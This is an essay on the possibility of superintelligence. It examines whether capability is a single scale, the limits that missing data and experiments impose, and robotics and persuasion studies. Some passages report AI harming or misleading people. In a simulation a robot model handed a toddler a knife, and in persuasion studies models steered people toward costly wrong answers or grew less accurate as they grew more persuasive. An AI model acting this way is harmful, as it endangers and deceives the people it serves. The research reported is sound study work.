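The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who want to replace statistical methods like these, points out that the methods also miss any ability that all models have or all lack. Suppose no model can detect an enlarged liver by touch. Every model would score zero on a test of that skill, and the test would add nothing to any component, even though doctors need the skill. The general factor among AI models therefore describes only how they differ, so the models could fit perfectly on one scale and still all lack an ability that people have.

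The ADeLe Team instead chose 18 abilities in advance, such as attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and rated how much of each a task requires. Comparing these ratings with a model's abilities helps predict whether it will solve a given problem. Given one problem that a model solved and one that it failed, both from unfamiliar kinds of task, the method correctly picked the solved one between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Choosing the abilities in advance avoids the problem of invisible ones only if the list includes every important ability.

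### Rankings without distances

Even a perfect ranking of models would not show how far apart they are. An online essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure shows this distance. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30.

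Suppose three successive models correctly answer 50%, 73% and 88% of the questions on a benchmark. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure their progress.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 73 | 88 | 23 | 15 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Epoch's curve, with a slope of 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

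Progress slows down by the first measure, speeds up by the second and is steady by the third, although the order of the models never changes. Epoch's index uses the third, and the essay objects that other curves would fit the data as well and give different distances between models. Changing the curve usually makes only a modest difference to the overall picture. The essay's more serious objection is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If the range of difficulty that a typical benchmark covers changes over time, the index can rise faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the models.

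Epoch AI agrees that the units are arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares the index with IQ. But it says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* relies on this equal spacing when it reports that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Measuring capability by how long tasks take a person gives a similar date for the speed-up but a very different curve. The essay notes that if capability rose in proportion to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it.

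Superintelligence is usually defined as intelligence that "greatly exceeds" that of humans, but a ranking can show only that a machine is ahead, not by how much.

### Jagged ability in current systems

A system with jagged ability is far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, shows how much a system's profile can depend on how people test it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes it as a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

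ARC Prize's results page for November 2026 lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

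The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference, scoring 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none. Memory between moves therefore mattered more than extra reasoning. As with Dettmers's coding agents, a single score for the model alone omits much of what determines the result.

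Other models do well on the earlier puzzles, which show a few examples and ask for the answer, but almost completely fail the games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

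Inkling 2 Small is two points behind GPT-6.2 on the first version but 97 points behind on the third. Differences in setup may explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it.

OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own work (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The time a person needs is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI system.

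Jagged results like these are compatible with a single scale among AI models. In Epoch's formula, a model with one overall capability level can score 79% on one set of tasks and 25% on another because the second set is harder for AI. The near-total failures on ARC-AGI-3 could likewise mean that the test is difficult and has a steep slope, so that a modest gain in capability raises a model's score from near zero to near perfect. A second dimension becomes necessary when the order of difficulty differs between test-takers. If another company's agents wrote serving code well but monitored training runs badly, a single capability level could not explain both companies' results. The order of difficulty already differs between people and AI models, so comparing them requires several scales.

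### Results that would favour each explanation

Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and was not in the models' training data, then checking whether it ranks the models in the same order as the general factor. The models would have to come from about the same date, because otherwise general progress would make the rankings agree under either explanation. The two explanations also suggest training experiments.

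| Test | Result that favours one underlying ability | Result that favours many separate abilities |
|---|---|---|
| A new, unusual benchmark | It ranks models in much the same order as the index | Its order is unrelated to the index |
| Extra training in one field | Scores in distant fields rise too | Only that field and its neighbours improve |
| A company stops buying data for one field | Its models keep improving there | Progress there stalls |

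Outsiders can rarely run the training experiments, and it is hard for them to make a benchmark that is new to the models because they don't know everything the models were trained on. ARC-AGI-3 was unusual when it came out in March 2026, but nearly every model failed it, so it couldn't be used to rank them. By the time some models succeeded, developers had had months to prepare. The models that now lead on it are also among the best on the earlier puzzles. One underlying ability could explain this, but so could companies working to improve their models at everything.

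Whether AI abilities fit on one scale affects how a superintelligence could come about more than whether one is possible. If one ability underlies the rest, progress in mathematics and programming, where systems can check their own answers, should carry over to medicine and politics. If the abilities are separate, a machine could still surpass people in every domain, and would then rank above them however the domains were weighted. But its developers would need suitable training material for each domain, including domains where none exists yet.

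## Whether computation can replace knowledge gained from the world

No amount of computing power can answer some questions, because the information needed to answer them is missing. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make this point in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients recover after a treatment, but it learns the outcome for only 80% of them. If 60% of those patients recovered, the overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the other patients recovered, to 68%, if all of them did.

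Every rate in this range fits the records equally well, so a faster computer could not determine which is correct. More patients would not narrow the range either if a fifth of them still went missing. Unlike ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows, the range is always as wide as the missing share. Only a different kind of data or an assumption can narrow it.

| What the hospital adds | Possible recovery rate |
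|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–68% |
| It traces half of the missing patients and finds that 40% of them recovered | 52–62% |
| It assumes the missing patients' rate is within 10 points of the others' | 58–62% |
| It assumes the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others | 60% |

Stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable answers, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Here both assumptions would be doubtful, because the traced patients did 20 points worse than the rest.

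The range can be so wide that the data rule out almost nothing. In a May 2024 election poll, fewer than 1.4% of people responded, and 54.4% of those supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Pollsters usually get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do.

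Comparing treatments creates the same problem even when the records are complete, because nobody can observe how a patient who took drug A would have done on drug B. Suppose half the patients take each drug, and 60% recover on A and 50% on B. We can conclude only that between 30% and 80% would have recovered if everyone had taken A, and between 25% and 75% if everyone had taken B. B could be the better drug if doctors gave A to healthier patients. Assigning the drugs at random in a trial justifies assuming that the two groups are alike on average, which no calculation could do.

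Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current AI will handle missing data better than people do. They found that machine-learning researchers mostly fill gaps by assuming that missing cases resemble observed ones. But a language model can calculate the ranges above as easily as an economist can, so this finding reflects researchers' habits more than a limit on machines. The logical limit applies equally to every mind. It rules out a machine that knows everything, but not one that knows far more than we do or is better at deciding which missing patients to trace.

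### Facts to work out and facts to observe

The limit applies only to facts that don't follow from what a system already knows. A computer can find the thousandth prime number from the definition of a prime, without any observations, but someone has to look up a stranger's birthday because it doesn't follow from other people's birthdays.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examines which kind of fact a scientific discovery is. It starts from a result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why language models state falsehoods. They assume that true statements are extremely rare among plausible ones, and that the training data give little reason to favour one unseen statement over another. Under these assumptions, the expected share of any learning algorithm's guesses that are unseen truths is at most roughly e^(−m), where m measures how rare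 true statements are. If m is 20, that is about two in a billion.

This would make discovery practically impossible, but the assumptions fit birthdays much better than laws of nature. A planet's past positions, for example, give good reason to favour some predictions of its next position over others. The paper places discoveries between arbitrary facts and facts that follow a system, because scientists often reach them by guessing an explanation and then testing it. How much computation can contribute therefore depends on how far existing knowledge narrows the possibilities.

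### Thinkism and the limits on what intelligence achieves

Kevin Kelly called the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism", in a 2008 essay of that name. He was answering forecasts that superhuman AI would soon end ageing. To learn whether a treatment slows ageing, researchers have to wait for cells and bodies to age, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, he argued, no AI could read about every past fission experiment and then produce a working fusion reactor in a day. Kelly accepted that AI would accelerate science. His objection concerns how fast a superintelligence could get results, so it applies even if such a machine is possible.

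In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei asked how much more a society achieves when it adds intelligence and holds everything else fixed. He listed five limits on the gain: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. A lack of data limits particle physicists, for example, who have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.

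Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought AI would get around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing faster laboratory methods. He also thought many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Slow thinking explains only part of that delay, because researchers spent some of those years finding out by experiment how CRISPR works.

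Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence. More compute would help with some of them but not with others.

| Limit | Example | Whether more compute helps |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light | No |
| Real time | A study of ageing mice takes as long as the mice take to age | Only if a simulation can replace the study |
| Physical manipulation | Building a laboratory takes time, energy and materials | A little, through better planning |
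| Observability | No instrument measures every air current exactly | Very little without better measurements |
| Complexity | No computer could search every possible game of chess | Not for perfect play, but shortcuts allow very strong play |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | No |

They add that it is hard to tell from the list whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. A problem that is too hard to solve exactly can still have approximate solutions that are good enough.

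Weather forecasting shows how a limit on observation differs from a limit on computation. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by about 20 days. A larger computer using the old measurements would add almost nothing once its model of the atmosphere was accurate. Other systems are hard to predict even with perfect measurements. Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, uses the term "computational irreducibility" for cases where the only way to find out what known rules lead to is to apply them step by step. More compute helps in those cases only by completing the steps faster.

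### The data wall

The data wall is the point at which developers run out of suitable new data for training larger models. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, replying to Aschenbrenner in Nautilus, argued that absorbing Wikipedia and Google Books was the easy part. Future systems also need to learn what people know but haven't written down, and properties of objects that video doesn't show, and a better algorithm cannot learn these from data that don't contain them.

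Hossenfelder also thinks that much existing knowledge goes unused because nobody can read the whole scientific literature. An AI that could read it might notice that a drug that failed against one disease should work against another, or that someone in a different field has already solved a hard mathematical problem. In cases like these, the necessary observations already exist, and compute can supply the reading time that people lack.

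Developers can also train models on text that other models generate, but this can lose information. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate generates 1,000 realistic patient records. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A new model trained only on those records would never learn that the disease exists, however much computation it used. Genewein and colleagues report evidence that models plateau and even degenerate when developers repeatedly train them on their own output in this simple way. The results are better when a system improves its answers before training on them, as AlphaZero does, provided there is a way to tell which answers are good.

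Even unlimited records of what experts do may not be enough for a model to learn how to act. Suppose surgeons operate only after seeing a tumour on a scan, and a model learns from their notes but never sees the scans. It will correctly learn that patients who have operations have tumours. If it then recommends an operation, it may treat its own recommendation as evidence that the patient has a tumour. Learning from the results of its own actions would correct the mistake. Genewein and colleagues list this among several problems that have eased in newer models but might still require major changes in how developers train AI.

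### The abstraction barrier

A system might have all the data it needs and still lack the concepts to make sense of them. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind report, calls this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from text, in which people have already divided the world into forces, genes and prices. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because connecting physical reality to symbols requires a being that has experiences. He developed the argument in a 2026 paper about consciousness, *The Abstraction Fallacy*.

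To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Isaac Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

This is probably right, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing concepts. The model would also lack more than two centuries of measurements, and no human reader of the same books worked out general relativity either. A fairer test would end the training text just before a discovery, when the necessary observations already existed. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and testing whether it can discover special relativity.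 It points out that before many scientific revolutions, scientists already had the data but lacked the insight.

More thinking about existing results could in principle have produced special relativity sooner, and cases like this count in favour of thinkism. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists kept believing in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it become shorter by just enough to hide the effect. Albert Einstein later proposed special relativity, which did without the ether.

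In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a mechanism for abduction, or proposing a new explanation for what one observes. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths, and in 1900 Planck avoided this conclusion only by adding an assumption that came from neither the data nor existing theory.

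The line between recombining old concepts and creating new ones is less sharp than this suggests. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that James Clerk Maxwell first imagined electromagnetic fields as tiny spinning vortices, a mechanical picture made of familiar parts. Physicists later dropped the vortices and kept the equations. If new concepts can come from old ones in this way, a machine good at recombination might sometimes produce them too.

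### Tests with old physics and old books

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model can recognise a conceptual breakthrough. The researchers showed an open model with 20 billion parameters two explanations of the same evidence and asked which one reinterpreted it. They used three historical cases, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, and two invented ones. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used the real names, but only 48% when they disguised them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the relativity case stayed at 100% even in disguise because the model could recognise the formula. This suggests that the model was mostly remembering history. However, the model was small, and the test had only five cases.

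In another experiment, more capable models had to reason within Aristotle's physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports that they passed six of 15 trials. GPT passed four of five, Claude two and Gemini none. In most of the failures, the models slipped back into Newton's concepts. This shows how strongly training shapes their thinking, but a modern physicist might slip too, and setting aside a familiar concept is a different skill from inventing a new one.

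Researchers have also begun to build models like the one in the thought experiment. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Its developers, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, repeat Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They had 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while large public collections of modern text contain up to three trillion. If such a model failed, the cause could therefore be the smaller amount of training text rather than an abstraction barrier.

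A success would also be hard to interpret. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning about observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But someone who already knew the answer chose the observations, and knowing which puzzles matter is a large part of a discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models, which may have passed on later ideas.

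### The embodied bottleneck and ways around it

A new concept has to be tested against the world, and that takes time. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. An AI might propose a new physical law in seconds, but confirming it takes as long as the chemical reactions, construction work or biological processes involved. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, for example, but astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test its prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight. If superintelligence requires new concepts of this kind, its growth may depend on the pace of experimental science rather than computing.

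Simulation removes the wait for real-world results when researchers know the rules well enough, as they did for AlphaGo Zero. Genewein and colleagues describe a broader example, Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks in a simulated world. But nobody knows all the rules of the human body. If a simulation of a new drug leaves out a liver enzyme that turns the drug into a poison, running it a billion times will not reveal the danger. The result depends on what the researchers assumed, as it did with the hospital's missing patients.

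Choosing experiments better can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose one of 1,000 chemical samples is contaminated, and a test can detect contamination even in a mixture. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer method is to mix drops from half the samples, test the mixture, and repeat with whichever half contains the contaminated sample. This takes ten tests, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one.

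With more planning, the chemist can run all ten tests at the same time. She numbers the samples in binary, so that each has its own ten-digit pattern of ones and zeros. Mixture 1 contains every sample whose first digit is one, mixture 2 every sample whose second digit is one, and so on. The ten results then give the digits of the contaminated sample's number. If a test takes a day, planning has reduced the time needed from 500 days to one.

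But no amount of intelligence can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten tests, since each yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities. Planning also cannot make each test faster. If researchers want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, running many trials at once still takes ten years, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome, and they would need long-term data to show that it does.

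Automated laboratories increase the number of experiments that can be run. *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) reports that a robot, Adam, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Such laboratories make it practical for an AI system to learn from its own experiments, which could help with both the abstraction barrier and the data wall. But automation replaces only the manual work and still requires the experiments, which supports the view that a system must get some of its knowledge from the world.

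### How different fields check answers

Progress in AI has been fastest where a computer can check the answers. Computation alone achieves less as checking becomes slower and more expensive.

| Field | What checks an answer | What limits the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program that verifies each step of a proof | Computing time |
| Programming | Tests that run the program | Computing time, and whether the tests cover what users need |
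| Protein design | A laboratory measurement | Making and testing each protein |
| New medicines | Trials in patients | How long the treatment takes to work or do harm |
| School policy | Pupils' later lives | Many years, with no chance to rerun them |

Mathematics produced the clearest success. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the exact statement experts had already agreed on, and several independently written programs had checked the proof. Neither finding the proof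 nor checking it required new observations of the physical world.

Proteins designed by computer still needed laboratory testing. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

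A success rate of 11% is very useful when testing is cheap. If each design succeeds or fails independently, 20 designs give about a 90% chance of at least one that binds. If better models raised the rate to 50%, four designs would be enough. That would cut the laboratory work by 80%, but somebody would still have to test the four. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must then prove safe and effective in people.

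The computation also depends on earlier experiments. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining in laboratories. AlphaFold could then predict the structures of many proteins that nobody had measured. In this case, computation replaced many experiments, but only because researchers had already done so many others.

### Whether the Riemann proof counts against the abstraction barrier

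The proof shows that even if the barrier exists, AI can get results far beyond what people had achieved. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years with the same definitions and much of the same literature. Genewein and colleagues ask whether AI's superhuman results come only from speed and memory. If this one did, speed and memory were enough to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

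Whether the proof required new concepts is harder to say. The Lean community blog refers to "the new ideas in this proof" and looks forward to mathematicians explaining them. Michael Rubinstein began such an explanation, with help from several AI systems, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which lists the published results that the proof uses. The proof therefore builds on human mathematics, as nearly all new proofs do. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. If mathematicians use definitions from the proof to solve unrelated problems, that will be good evidence that it contains new concepts and not just a very long combination of old ones.

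Even then, the result would refute only part of Lerchner's argument. It would show that a machine can form useful new concepts within mathematics, where a concept has to be consistent and help to prove something. A concept in physics or biology also has to match what instruments measure. But Lerchner's claim that only an experiencing being can connect reality to symbols seems too strong. A thermometer connected to a computer turns heat into numbers without experiencing anything, and a program can look for new patterns in those numbers. It is still unclear whether the program can find concepts as useful as "temperature" or "energy".

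### How far thinking can stand in for experiments

Economists ask a similar question about any two inputs, such as workers and machines: if one becomes plentiful and the other stays scarce, how much does output grow? They measure the answer with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one replaces the other. A standard formula for research that needs both thinking and experiments is

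output = (½ × thinking^r + ½ × experiments^r)^(1/r)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of thinking times experiments. The next table shows what happens to output, starting from 1, if AI multiplies the amount of thinking while the number of experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity | 100 times the thinking | 1,000,000 times the thinking |
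|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

Output has a ceiling, however much thinking is added, only if the elasticity is below 1. In this example, the ceiling is 2 when the elasticity is 0.5. A modest change in the elasticity therefore matters more for output than whether thinking increases a hundredfold or a millionfold.

The maximum speedup depends on how much of the work is thinking. For biology to go ten times as fast, as Amodei expects, waiting for experiments would have to take up no more than a tenth of the time now, or AI would also have to make the experiments shorter or fewer, which is what his forecast relies on.

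Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Experiments in this field also run on computers, so the two inputs are researchers' thinking and the compute for testing their ideas. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, so thinking could readily replace experiments, but it was close to zero when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models.

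The estimates differ because a lab that gets ten times as much compute cannot run any more full-size experiments if the leading models also need ten times as much. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the higher estimate is the better guide, and millions of artificial researchers could greatly speed up progress. If they have to test ideas at full size, those researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Data from four companies cannot show which estimate is right, and an answer for AI research would not carry over to medicine, where researchers cannot test treatments on a smaller, faster version of a patient.

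Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but this does not settle the question either. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their count also reflects spending on equipment and test chips. Part of the 18-fold increase therefore came from more experiments. Genewein and colleagues suggest running more artificial researchers, but acknowledge that this would add only thinking. Those researchers would still have to share the same laboratories and test factories until someone built more.

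## Whether cognitive ability becomes control over things and people

A system can fail to change the world because it lacks skill or because nobody has given it the right body, bank account or legal authority. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the system what it needs and seeing whether it still fails. They have tried this with robots, conversations and a small shop.

### Language models in control of a robot

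In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and a different layout.

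The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts at the other five tasks, which included making a winning chess move, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

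Every model had a body and permission to use it, so these failures reflect a lack of skill. The missing skill is probably dexterity rather than reasoning. A model that can find a checkmate can also work out that clothes go in the drum, but it may still be unable to get robot fingers around a soft sleeve.

Simulations only approximate real cloth and friction, so success in one may not carry over to a real robot. Tests on real robots show lower success rates, but they are rising quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from XDOF, a robotics company that tests models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

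According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model still fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on another test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computation. Playground, which evaluates robot software, projects that the success rate will reach about nine in ten within a year if improvement continues at its pace since September, but only about one in four if it returns to its two-year trend. The faster projection relies on three months of data, and most of the improvement in those months came from two models released eight days apart.

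### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the robot's joints directly. The same models can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, separate software that has already learned to turn simple commands into movement. People similarly decide to cross a room without working out what each muscle should do.

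新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar split in simulation, where four leading language models competed against software built specifically for robots. The language models were far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the specialised software at tasks that involve handling objects, such as opening doors and pouring.

Some of the handling errors came from missing knowledge. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so the robot's arms were capable of the task. A more knowledgeable model might not have needed the hint.

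A model also did worse when the researchers stopped telling it how far its movements had missed their targets. Its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. A more intelligent model might guess the arm's position more accurately, but it would still do better with a measurement.

Newer models have quickly closed the knowledge part of the gap. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who were not robotics experts to program a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on every task the teams had completed. The tasks had not changed, so the improvement came from the model. But the humans were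 beginners, and most of the work was programming, where language models are strongest. Ilie and colleagues say language models are far from having solved robotics.

Good judgement in conversation also does not guarantee good judgement when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rates do not predict how often this would happen in a home. They attribute many of the failures to models not understanding their surroundings, which a written description would have spelled out.

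Developers usually teach robots the missing physical skills through demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says that a person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. Robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter from video alone, though he had expected both tasks to require a sense of force. He had underestimated what more data could do, but someone still had to do the task to produce that data.

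### A car factory and the open road

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest specialised model, which controls a robot directly from camera images and instructions. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes its trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots succeeded 96% of the time at picking loose metal brackets out of bins and placing them in the right containers.

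This was a proof of concept. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. What counts as one success also matters. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a set of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time. A factory that needs complete sets would have to check more than half of them by hand or have the robot detect its own errors.

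The 96% success rate is also a poor guide to how the model does at other work. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model had never managed to close the lid or sweep up the rubbish. According to 宋, the head of the company that makes the humanoid said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real production line. Skill learned for a task therefore transferred well to the production line. This is encouraging for factories, but it does not show that the robot could learn a new job by thinking about it.

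Driverless cars have a much longer record. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

These facts are compatible. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided at the closure, so the incident would not appear in the injury figures. Those figures mostly reflect everyday situations, and a car can handle these better than people do while mishandling a rare one that most people would understand at once. Waymo's record shows that a machine can surpass humans at a dangerous physical task in the real world. But Waymo built its system for driving, so the record is evidence of specialised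 skill, not of general intelligence turning into physical control.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion needs no body, so one might expect a language model to do well at it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model that was trying to change their minds, then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100.

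A conversation with an AI model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a single persuasive message did, and about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. Training a model with ten times as much compute added only about 1.6 points. Training specifically for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

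Unlike those experiments, another 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, compared a model with human persuaders. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more answers than human persuaders who were paid for success, even when it was steering people towards wrong answers that cost them money.

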